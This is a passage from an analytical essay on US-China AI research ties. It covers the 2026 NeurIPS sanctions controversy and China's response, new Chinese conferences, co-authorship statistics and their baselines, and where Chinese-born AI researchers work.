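*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* places Huawei and SMIC on the list of military-industrial companies, not on the SDN list. That listing bars American funds from buying SMIC's shares but does not stop an American professor from reviewing a paper by one of its engineers. Press reports confused the lists. Caixin, as relayed in Taiwan, placed Huawei, SMIC and several other Chinese technology companies on the SDN list, while other reports described the banned organisations as those on the Entity List. The revised rule still excludes some Chinese organisations, because the SDN list has about 873 Chinese entries (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

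A similar dispute arose in 2019, after the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many engineering journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the CCF protested then too. The department resolved the matter by clarifying that export controls did not cover peer review. The controls explicitly exempt fundamental research, which broadly means research intended for publication.

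Sanctions law is less clear. It exempts the import and export of information, so an American can buy a finished book by a sanctioned author. The exemption may not cover reviewing and editing, because they help to create the work. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get the government's permission to edit papers from countries under American embargoes. This allowed IEEE to continue reviewing and editing papers from Iran, Cuba and Sudan, among other places. The decision concerned authors in embargoed countries and did not settle what a conference may do for an organisation on the SDN list.

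In a 2024 legal settlement, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service, provided that no money changed hands and nobody gave technical assistance, among other conditions. A reviewer who tells an author how to repair an experiment might be giving that kind of assistance, but no court has ruled on the question.

NeurIPS's solution is therefore more fragile than IEEE's. IEEE could rely on a clarification from the department that enforced the rules, whereas NeurIPS acted on its own reading of the law. OFAC had issued no comparable guidance when *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* appeared. A change in enforcement or more cautious lawyers could bring back the wider ban. Yasser Roudi, a physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it had asked OFAC for a waiver.

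### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

After the apology, CAST issued a second notice that kept the measures but described them more gently, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*. CAST would not pay for attendance, but scholars could use other funding or their own money. It called submitting papers a legitimate academic right and promised not to attach political or moral meaning to it. CAST still recognised NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier. Scholars could ask the relevant national society to assess their 2026 papers and could then get credit for them. CAST left open how it would treat papers from 2027 onwards.

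As written, this is closer to a withdrawal of support than to a boycott. Researchers had to guess how their own universities would interpret it, with little time before the May paper deadline. A past area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his collaborators worked in different places under different constraints. These interviews are good evidence that researchers were worried in April, but two anonymous accounts cannot show how many people stayed away.

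The CCF had also lowered the rank of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), an older and broader meeting, in its catalogue. Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to it than anyone else in 2026, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, though visas kept many of them from attending. If the lower rank did not deter them, CAST's measures may not have deterred many from NeurIPS, which is more prestigious and whose papers help researchers find jobs worldwide. The comparison is limited because a lower rank is not a call for a boycott, and researchers may fear being judged politically more than losing credit.

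Chinese participation appears to be continuing. In the autumn, the conference website still listed the organisers from Peking University and Ant Group. Liu Tie-Yan, who spent much of his career at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, will be the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). His invitation shows that NeurIPS wants Chinese scientists to attend, and his acceptance suggests that a prominent Chinese scientist can do so without much political risk.

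No public count of the 2026 submissions by country seems to exist yet, and the Sydney meeting has not opened. A boycott would appear first in submissions, but Praas and colleagues counted accepted papers. China's share was also rising quickly before the dispute. At ICLR, which had chosen its 2026 papers by then, mainland institutions contributed to 43.7 per cent of accepted papers and American ones to 31.9 per cent, 鉅亨網 reported. China's share at NeurIPS would probably have risen without the dispute, so a stable share might still mean that some authors stayed away.

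### Host cities and second sites

The sanctions rules apply to the foundation wherever it meets, including at the Australian conference that the dispute concerned. Some researchers proposed moving the foundation abroad, but this would help only in part, because American reviewers and organisers would still be US persons, who may not provide services to an organisation on the SDN list. Visa rules, however, depend on the host country, which organisers can choose.

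Between 2010 and 2025, NeurIPS held its main meeting six times in the United States, six times in Canada, twice in Spain and twice online only. In 2026 all three leading machine learning conferences have their main sites outside the United States. ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro and ICML in Seoul, and NeurIPS has chosen Sydney. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because getting an American visa takes him so much time. He told The Transmitter that he would be happy for conferences to leave the United States, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, agreed.

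NeurIPS has also begun to divide its meeting between cities. In 2025 it added a second site in Mexico City, and its announcement mentioned both visa difficulties and growing attendance. The site drew 463 people, while San Diego drew about 24,500. The 2026 division is more even, with 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. NeurIPS asked authors which city they preferred before assigning their papers. A researcher in Shanghai who doubts that the United States will grant a visa can choose Sydney, and a foreign student in the United States who is afraid to leave the country can choose Atlanta.

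Both can then present their work, but they will not meet each other. Extra sites work well for publication, which hardly requires a meeting, but much less well for conversation between the two countries, because researchers kept apart by visa rules are likely to choose different cities. A single meeting in a country that admits nearly everyone would do more for contact, if the organisers could find a venue there for 25,000 people. Even then, some Chinese researchers would probably fail to get visas, as some did for IJCAI.

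### New conferences in China

Another answer to these problems for Chinese institutions is to hold the important meetings at home. On 28 March, a day after the apology, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued that the countermeasures might speed up the development of China's own conferences and journals, and that a mature scientific power should help make the rules. CAST and other national bodies then asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how the events could become more competitive, a scientist involved in one of them told The Wire China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on social media that Chinese researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

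The most ambitious new venue is WAIC-Academic, part of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held annually in Shanghai. A month before it opened, 郑 (2026) reported in *上海2026世界人工智能大会首设AI顶级学术会议* that the organisers planned a top-level international research conference. It presented its first papers on 18 July. The organisers accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, according to 东方财富网's *中国发起 面向世界 首届世界人工智能大会·学术正式亮相* (2026). The international publisher Springer Nature publishes the papers, and authors can use them in applications for degrees, grants and promotion.

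The organisers of WAIC-Academic also changed the review process, arguing that anonymous review produces uneven judgments and does not remove bias. An AI system first checks each paper's format, data and logic, and then members of the programme committee review it. While authors reply to the criticisms, any committee member may read and comment on any paper. This is manageable with 282 papers but would be much harder at the size of NeurIPS.

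WAIC-Academic is still tiny, and only eight of its accepted papers came from overseas. It is also unclear whether the dispute prompted it. The organizers had reviewed and selected papers by mid-July, so they must have begun planning no later than spring, and perhaps well before. China already had large AI meetings. China.org.cn's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held its eighth annual conference in June. Two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, were at the opening, including Whitfield Diffie, an American pioneer of modern cryptography.

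Diffie's visit shows that a conference in China can also bring the two communities together, but foreigners would have to attend in large numbers and submit their best work. An American researcher has little reason to send a paper to a new conference in Shanghai that employers at home have never heard of, while a Chinese researcher may have good career reasons to if CAST and the universities reward it. Rival conferences could therefore draw Chinese researchers away from NeurIPS long before they attract many Americans.

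### Repair or a lasting lesson

The dispute can be read in two ways. One reading is that an international community noticed a bad rule and got rid of it in four days, without help from either government. The other is that Chinese institutions learned that an American foundation could suddenly exclude them, and began to prepare for it to happen again. Paul Triolo, who studies relations between the two countries at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, called the episode "a potential watershed moment" in WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

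The optimistic story fits what happened to the rule, since Huawei and SMIC can submit again and NeurIPS has now stated in writing that it will consider their work. The story fits less well with what CAST did, which was to keep its measures even after obtaining most of what the protesters had asked for. CAST could have ended them on 27 March if it had wanted only to get the companies back in. Keeping them makes more sense if it wanted to warn other foreign conferences or steer Chinese researchers towards domestic ones, although officials may just have been reluctant to back down in public.

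The second story is therefore probably right about what Chinese institutions intend, but there is little sign so far that they can do it. NeurIPS received about 76 times as many papers in 2025 as WAIC-Academic did in 2026, and its prestige comes from decades of influential work. Chinese researchers also have strong personal reasons to keep publishing there. Officials can, however, quickly change the value of a NeurIPS paper inside China. CAST's decision about 2027 will be a better guide to its plans than attendance in Sydney, because many researchers were already working on their 2026 papers when the dispute began.

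## Joint papers between American and Chinese institutions

Many papers at NeurIPS come from contact between researchers that began long before the conference. Researchers in the United States and China who write a paper together have to agree on a question, divide the work and decide what the results mean, which usually takes months. Scholars therefore measure scientific ties between states mainly by co-authorship, in which researchers at institutions in two or more countries sign the same paper.

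Americans write more AI papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other country. But the number of these joint papers is lower than it would be if chance decided which countries worked together, given the size of the two research communities.

### What a joint paper records

Most counts depend on affiliations, the employers that authors list under their names, and ignore nationality. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford who writes with her American supervisor adds only to the American total. If she writes with a former classmate at Tsinghua, the paper is joint, though both authors are Chinese. A researcher with posts in both countries may alone make a paper joint. A paper by Microsoft staff in Beijing and near Seattle can also count as joint, although they all work for one American company.

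Another problem is that a long author list can link an American and a Chinese researcher who have never communicated. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a paper with 100 authors that summarised the results of a set of competitions and listed the members of all the teams.

Much contact between researchers, such as a visiting lecture or advice to a former student, produces no joint paper, and a company may not let its staff publish at all. Joint papers also appear well after the contact that led to them, so a fall in one year may reflect fewer visits two or three years earlier.

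Many joint papers come from scientists who have moved between the two countries. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) examined about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It compared scientists who had moved with scientists who had not, matched by career length, number of papers and citations. Among scientists who had left the United States for China, 54 per cent of later papers had a co-author in the United States, compared with 3 per cent for the matched scientists in China. In the other direction, the figures were 42 and 1.5 per cent.

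These ties last. Scientists who moved to China still wrote about 36 per cent of their papers with someone in the United States ten years later, down from 57 per cent just after the move. Among those who moved to the United States, the share of papers with a co-author in China rose slightly over the decade, from 45 to 51 per cent.

Joint papers often come from researchers who kept working with old colleagues after changing countries, and these relationships are the most likely to involve trust. But they depend on people having moved, so if fewer scientists move now, the number of joint papers will probably keep falling for years afterwards.

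### The counts since 2010

*China and the United States* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported 9,660 joint American and Chinese AI papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. The next largest pair, the United States and Britain, had 3,560. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reported more than 46,000 joint American and Chinese papers over ten years, using data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

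Stanford HAI also reported a slight fall since 2019. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the project behind the figures, could not tell whether the fall was real or the database was missing recent papers. Missing papers now look like the better explanation. ETO found a rise of about 3 per cent from 2020 to 2021. Stanford's next annual report, which Li and colleagues cite, found a rise of 2.1 per cent, the smallest since 2010. If the smallest change since 2010 was a rise, the earlier fall had evidently disappeared once the data were more complete. The figure for the most recent year in any of these counts may be too low for the same reason.

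*New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes an analysis of AI publications up to 2024 by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science. Hook found that China was the top collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union, but relied on collaboration less than any of them did.

This imbalance comes largely from China's growth. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025. Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 papers, 100 of them together. If one country's output doubles while the number of joint papers stays the same, its collaboration rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and its partner's rate does not change. Something similar has happened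 with the United States and China. In a set of almost 500,000 AI papers, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) found that American papers increasingly had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped since 2017.

WIRED counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, or 2.7 per cent. In 2024 there were 134 among 4,497, or 3.0 per cent. With so few joint papers, a difference of 0.3 percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the two years do not establish a decline in their share.

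Li and colleagues also found that American and Chinese researchers work together less in machine learning than in neighbouring fields. They studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. Between 2020 and 2024, work between the two countries made up about 12.4 per cent of international collaboration across five branches of AI, more than for any other pair of countries. In machine learning its share was only about 8 per cent, lower than the figures for Britain and Germany. All international collaboration in machine learning also fell sharply in those years, to about 5 per cent of pairs of co-authors. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between the two governments are to blame.

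Gaps in the data may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free database of publications, and their list of highly cited papers gives no institution for the lead author of BERT, a famous Google language model. In the same years, their figures show companies taking part in only 11 per cent of machine learning papers, which is hard to believe given how much Google, Alibaba and Huawei publish. If OpenAlex is missing many authors' employers, both company research and international research will look rarer than they are.

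### How many joint papers to expect

Whether 2.7 per cent is low depends on what one would expect. A made-up example, which comes from none of these studies, shows how difficult it is to choose a baseline. Suppose that 34 per cent of a conference's authors work in the United States and 41 per cent in China, and that chance alone puts them into teams of four. The share of papers with at least one author from each country would be

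1 − 0.66⁴ − 0.59⁴ + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.69.

The second term is the share of papers with no American author, about 19 per cent, and the third is the share with no Chinese author, about 12 per cent. Papers with neither appear in both terms, so the last term adds them back once. By this calculation, 69 per cent of papers would have both American and Chinese authors, about 26 times the share at NeurIPS.

The team size is realistic, since *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* gives an average of 4.2 authors per paper in 2021. But the baseline also assumes that teams form at random, whereas researchers mostly write with people in their own laboratory, who share their language, supervisor and budget. With random teams, only about 1 per cent of papers would have four American authors and 3 per cent four Chinese authors, which is plainly wrong. A baseline like this mainly measures how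 laboratories work. If chance instead paired two whole laboratories for each paper, the share of joint papers would drop from 69 to 28 per cent, with no change in anyone's willingness to work with the other country.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used a better baseline. They started with papers that had coauthors in more than one country and looked at which countries those coauthors came from. Their OpenAlex data included nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they built a network of countries, with each link weighted by the number of papers that researchers in the two countries wrote together. They built a second network from citations, using another 1.2 million papers up to 2023 that cited the AI papers.

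The raw number of joint papers is a poor guide to how close two countries are. In 2021 researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But France accounted for about 5 per cent of Italy's 3,630 international collaborations that year and almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's 352. France therefore mattered more to Tunisian researchers than to Italian ones.

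To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues compared the real network with a null model, a picture of what the network would look like if countries had no preference for particular partners. The null model keeps two facts about each country: how many other countries it works with and how many international collaborations it has. Many networks fit those facts, so the researchers needed a way to assign each network W a probability P(W). They chose the probabilities that maximise the entropy

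S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W),

subject to each country's two totals being right on average. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the possible networks. Maximising it means assuming as little as possible beyond the two totals.

The researchers then generated 500 random networks for each year and calculated a z-score for every pair of countries:

z = (w − E[w]) / σ[w].

Here w is the real number of joint papers, E[w] is the average number in the random networks, and σ[w] is the standard deviation across those networks. A score of 0 means a pair wrote as many papers together as expected. Gallo and colleagues called a tie significant if its average score between 2017 and 2021 was above 2. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries. China had significant ties with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The tie between the United States and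 China was not significant.

The United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has risen steadily. But the number expected in a random network is higher and has risen faster, so the gap has widened since 2000. In such a network, the expected number of papers between two countries grows roughly with the product of their total international collaborations. If the United States and China both double their totals while those of other countries stay the same, the expected number of papers between them more than doubles. The two countries also cite each other less than expected, and that gap has widened over the same period.

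The threshold of 2 can identify unusually close ties but not unusually weak ones, because in this null model the standard deviation for a large pair is about as big as the expected number of joint papers. Two such countries could write no papers together and still score only about −1. The evidence for a shortfall is therefore the trend and two further checks. In one, Gallo and colleagues removed some of the variation between the random networks, and the divergence became stronger. In the other, they made random networks by repeatedly swapping partners between pairs of links, which keeps every country's total unchanged, and found the same divergence.

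The method also has other limitations. It counts only international papers, so it would not detect a general turn inward in which Chinese researchers wrote far more domestic papers but kept the same mix of foreign partners. It does not account for distance or language. It also relies on OpenAlex, and the researchers had to discard papers whose location they could not find. If papers from the leading machine learning conferences are more likely than others to lack this information, the results may describe the rest of AI research better than they describe NeurIPS.

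### Whether politics caused the gap

The gap began to open in the 2000s, long before the American government started investigating scientists for their links with China, so political hostility cannot explain its early years. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the countries with the largest output of AI papers are drifting apart from one another. Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with each other, and nobody attributes that to political rivalry. Researchers in small countries may seek partners in large ones, which would leave the large ones with fewer joint papers than the null model predicts.

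Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States over the same period. Nor can language and time zone explain why the gap widened, since those obstacles, though much larger for China, did not grow after 2000. The gap may have widened partly because China found new partners as its universities grew, and partly because both sides became cautious. Data that end in 2021 cannot separate the two explanations.

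The case for politics is better after 2019. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, used more than seven million papers on 74 technologies that it considers critical. It gave more weight to papers in which the two countries' authors made up more of the team, so one American and one Chinese author count for more if no Germans signed too. ASPI then divided the weighted number of joint papers, C, by the geometric mean of the two countries' total outputs, R₁ and R₂:

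intensity = C / √(R₁R₂).

Joint American and Chinese work peaked in 2019, even without adjusting for output. With that adjustment, it is drifting back towards its 2005 level. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter.

ASPI connects the turning point with American research security policy, and the timing fits. But the pandemic began within months of the peak, and China closed its borders to most visitors for about three years. AI may also differ from the other technologies on the list, since ETO found that joint AI papers were still rising slightly in 2021. Across all the sciences, the American share of China's papers began to fall earlier. It peaked in 2017 and had fallen by 6.4 per cent by 2023, the largest decline for any country in the data, according to an analysis published by Scientific American.

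Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science and Public Policy*, continue this history for AI up to 2025. They used 1.4 million publications to divide international collaboration into four phases. Western countries led a network with a single centre until 2009. China's rise produced a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 despite growing political strain, and since 2022 the network has been splitting in two. China now publishes the most, but the United States still has more influence over the structure of the network.

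A peak between 2017 and 2021 can be consistent with Gallo and colleagues' finding that the two countries diverged throughout those years, because collaboration can reach a record while falling further behind what the growth of both countries would predict. The fourth phase, which fits ASPI's figures, is more worrying for anyone who values these ties, because it suggests that the split has outlasted the pandemic. Joint work has not stopped, however, as the 141 papers at NeurIPS show.

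### Joint work on AI safety

Papers on AI safety matter more than most for cooperation between governments, because their authors have to agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour and how to test for it. Bucknall and colleagues used ETO's data to find where American safety researchers' foreign co-authors worked. Britain was the most common country until China overtook it in 2017, and China has stayed ahead since. However, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

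It is also hard to tell from the number of papers whether they deal with the dangers governments might negotiate over. "AI safety" is a broad label that can cover both a method for stopping a driverless car from misreading a road sign and a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. American and Chinese researchers can easily write a useful paper together about the first, but it would not give their governments a shared definition of a dangerous model. Reading the joint papers and sorting them by subject would be more informative than counting them.

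### Whether joint papers are better papers

Defenders of collaboration often argue that it improves the science. AlShebli and colleagues tested this by comparing the citations that joint papers received in their first two years with those received by papers from only one of the two countries. They matched the papers by year, team size and the last author's institution. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who by convention usually heads the laboratory.

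From 2000 to 2021, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors consistently did better than those without. For American-led papers, Chinese co-authors made no difference in the first decade but brought a significant advantage in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of the seven other branches of computer science studied, including databases and computer security.

The main objection is selection bias. Good researchers find foreign partners more easily and may work with them mainly on their most promising projects, in which case the joint papers would have attracted many citations anyway. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers with the same last author, and the citation advantage remained. But a professor's projects vary in quality, and the better ones may well be those shared with a colleague in Beijing. The other authors may also differ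 in ability, even when the last author is the same.

A joint paper may also gain citations because it has two home audiences. AlShebli and colleagues tested for this by ignoring American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led ones, which removes only one of the two audiences. When a Chinese scientist joins an American-led paper, her colleagues in China may cite it because they know her, and the test still includes their citations. Removing citations from both countries would have been more convincing.

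Conference acceptances are somewhat better evidence than citations, since reviewing is anonymous. AlShebli and colleagues found that a larger proportion of joint papers appeared at five top conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Some reviewers will have recognised papers from preprints, but acceptance depends less on an author's friends than citations do. This finding suggests that joint papers are better on average. It does not show that working together made them better, because selection would produce the same result.

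The study also raises the possibility that a break in collaboration would hurt the United States more than China. American papers with Chinese co-authors had the highest impact, but Chinese papers did better with co-authors from India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with Americans. AlShebli and colleagues describe this finding as exploratory. Selection also affects it, because a Chinese laboratory's rare Canadian partner may be more exceptional than one of its many American partners.

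A real improvement in research quality would alarm critics who fear speeding up China's progress, so it would not settle the argument about cooperation between rival states.

### Countries with ties to both

If direct ties between the United States and China weaken, researchers elsewhere might carry ideas between them. Gallo and colleagues traced how the ties of the 30 countries with the most AI papers changed between 2000 and 2021, and grouped the countries by direction. Some of the main examples are:

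| Direction since 2000 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States and away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards China and away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards China, with no clear trend for the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |
| Towards both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands |

These trends are in z-scores, so they can differ from trends in raw counts. Jack reports in *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China* that China accounts for a quarter of Britain's international AI collaborations, yet Gallo and colleagues find Britain moving away from China. As with the United States, the number of joint papers can be large and still fall short of what the growth of both countries would predict.

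Gallo and colleagues argue that the six countries moving towards both the United States and China reduce polarisation and keep knowledge flowing, and Zhang and colleagues want governments to strengthen such "bridge" nations. But whether any country counts as a bridge depends on the method used. When Gallo and colleagues made their random networks by swapping partners, no country was moving towards both the United States and China. France, Israel and the Netherlands, for example, were moving towards only one of them. The researchers trust their main method more, because nobody knows how many swaps are enough to make a network properly random. The divergence between the United States and China, unlike the bridges, appeared under every method.

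More recent figures also cast doubt on some of the six. A news report on ASPI's data, carried by ArcaMax, lists Canada and the Netherlands among the countries whose joint work with China is declining. ASPI found that Italy's collaboration with China, by contrast, has deepened steadily since the early 2010s, partly because Italian science was short of money after the debt crisis and Chinese science was not. ASPI's data cover many technologies besides AI, so Canadian and Dutch AI researchers may have kept their Chinese partners, but research security rules rarely single out one field.

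Gallo and colleagues think the European Union is especially well placed to connect the two sides because its members have ties in different directions. But its largest members would first need to work more closely with one another, since Gallo and colleagues' measure shows Europe as several national hubs surrounded by smaller partners. Hook, however, describes collaboration inside the EU as strong. A large number of European papers can support his description even if France and Germany write fewer together than the null model predicts.

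A country can have ties to both the United States and China without any one of its researchers having ties to both. One laboratory in Paris may work with Stanford while another works with Tsinghua, and the two may rarely speak. It would be better to count the researchers who have recently written papers with colleagues in both countries, and to check whether officials in either capital listen to them. The essential intermediary in the nuclear talks with China was one physicist, T. D. Lee, whom a national total would not have identified.

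Most of the six are also military allies of the United States, so Chinese officials may not regard them as neutral. ASPI places Japan among China's strategic competitors. Universities in the six countries could still be useful hosts. An American and a Chinese researcher who cannot easily work in each other's countries might spend a year in the same laboratory in Paris or Montreal, if both can get visas. Their paper would count in the statistics as French or Canadian unless they also listed their employers at home.

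## Chinese-born researchers in Western laboratories

Many joint papers between the United States and China exist because an author moved from one country to the other. A researcher who studied in Beijing and now works in California knows both research communities, speaks both languages and probably still has friends in Chinese laboratories. Such researchers are obvious candidates to help the two states understand each other.

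Several teams have counted Chinese-born researchers in Western laboratories, mostly by tracing the careers of people who publish at NeurIPS. The counts show fairly well where the researchers work. The evidence on whether the researchers bring the two governments closer consists mainly of interviews and individual careers.

### Where NeurIPS authors studied and where they work

MacroPolo, an American think tank that closed in 2025, made the first of these counts. Its staff drew random samples of accepted papers, with 675 authors for 2019 and 867 for 2022, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. They looked up each author's degrees and current employer on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. In these studies, a Chinese-origin researcher is anyone whose first degree is from a Chinese university.

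Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* They used AI tools to trace about 40 per cent of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a sample of 10,280 according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

| Percentage of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59 | 46 | 34 |
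| Working in China | 11 | 27 | 41 |
| With a first degree from China | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37 | 57 | 69 |

The 2019 figures come from a Carnegie article by Sheehan and Zhuang, and the later ones from another by Ma and Yang. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang put 42 per cent of authors in the United States and 28 per cent in China, while Ma and Yang give 46 and 27 per cent. MacroPolo recorded both where people worked and where their employers had their headquarters, which might explain the difference. The difference is smaller than MacroPolo's margin of error of 7 percentage points, and China overtakes the United States by 2025 on either set of figures.

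The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Its article, published in Spanish by La Nación as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, put 37 per cent of leading researchers in China and 32 per cent in the United States. Half had started out in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. These figures are all somewhat lower than Carnegie's, but the ranking is the same.

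Ma and Yang also report that the balance of talent flows between China and the United States was 30 to 1 in 2025, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. In 2025, for every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China, 30 with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States. The ratio does not measure how many researchers moved that year. The New York Times described the two groups as having made opposite journeys, in an article that The Straits Times also ran as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

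The fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 may mean little, because so few Americans work in China. In 2022, 38 per cent of top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA also ran as *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That would be about 150 people in MacroPolo's sample of 867. A ratio of 46 to 1 implies only about three Americans in China, and two more would have lowered it to 30. The 2025 ratio is probably based on about 50 Americans, so it is much more reliable than the fall.

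Ma and Yang report a net "brain gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These totals seem to have built up over whole careers, so they do not show that China lost 1,729 researchers in one year. Of the 10,280 researchers in the sample, 34 per cent worked in the United States and 13 per cent had first degrees from there, a difference of about 2,160 people. The same calculation for China gives a loss of about 1,640, which is close to the published figure given the rounding.

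### Why few leave while a smaller share arrives

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. On average, only about 2 per cent left each year. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent, but even 79 per cent would be high after years of worsening relations between the United States and China.

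Sheehan and Zhuang tracked researchers who had already reached the United States by 2019, so their result does not necessarily conflict with Ma and Yang's finding that 69 per cent of Chinese-origin researchers now work in China. Ma and Yang looked at everyone with a Chinese first degree who published in 2025, including many who were still at school or university in 2019 and never left China.

Published shares imply that researchers with Chinese first degrees at American institutions fell from about 16 per cent of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 to about 14 per cent in 2025. In 2019, 29 per cent of authors had Chinese first degrees, and 56 per cent of those were at American institutions. By 2025 the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees had risen by 4 points, which would take it from 38 to about 42 per cent, and 34 per cent of all authors worked in the United States. The Economist's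 figures imply about 11 per cent of all authors for 2025.

That share fell only modestly while NeurIPS grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to, by Ma and Yang's count, 5,823 in 2025, so the number of Chinese-origin authors in the United States must have risen a great deal. But they made up only about a quarter of all Chinese-origin authors in 2025, compared with more than half in 2019, because the number in China had grown much faster.

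So the inflow had shrunk relative to the supply of Chinese graduates, though probably not in absolute numbers. That may change, because conference papers reflect decisions people made years earlier. According to *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로*, an October 2026 report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, a careers adviser at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that the share of engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had dropped from about half before the pandemic to around a fifth. This is one adviser's estimate, but Tsinghua matters more than most universities because its graduates made up 4 per cent of all NeurIPS authors in The Economist's sample, against 1 per cent for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

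Returning home has also become more common. The Economist found that 28 per cent of Chinese researchers with foreign postgraduate degrees were back in China in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2019. These figures include people who left as soon as they graduated and people who had studied outside the United States, so they can rise even if established researchers in America mostly stay. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 70 per cent of the AI researchers around the student stayed and 30 per cent went back.

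Ma and Yang attribute the change to more jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. Estimates of the pay gap vary widely, possibly because they describe different jobs. Ma told an interviewer that Chinese salaries were now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, whereas World Journal's *頂尖華人學者加速離美* reports that some Silicon Valley jobs pay two to three times what large Chinese technology companies do. Headhunters quoted in Segye Ilbo say the Chinese offer is sometimes worth more after tax and living costs.

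### Staff lists at OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek

Conference samples are least informative about the companies that train the most capable models, which are the ones governments would most like to know about. Staff lists help to fill this gap. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited on GPT-5, its main model of 2025, and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The share among researchers alone was probably higher, since the list included marketing, design and leadership staff.

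Meta is a more extreme case. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining its new Superintelligence Lab, seven of them from China, Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. The Economist cites a leaked list of the lab's researchers, half of whom came from China. These few star hires cannot represent Meta's thousands of engineers, but three people familiar with its AI teams told Metz and Tan that colleagues jokingly tell newcomers to learn two languages, the company's own programming language and Mandarin.

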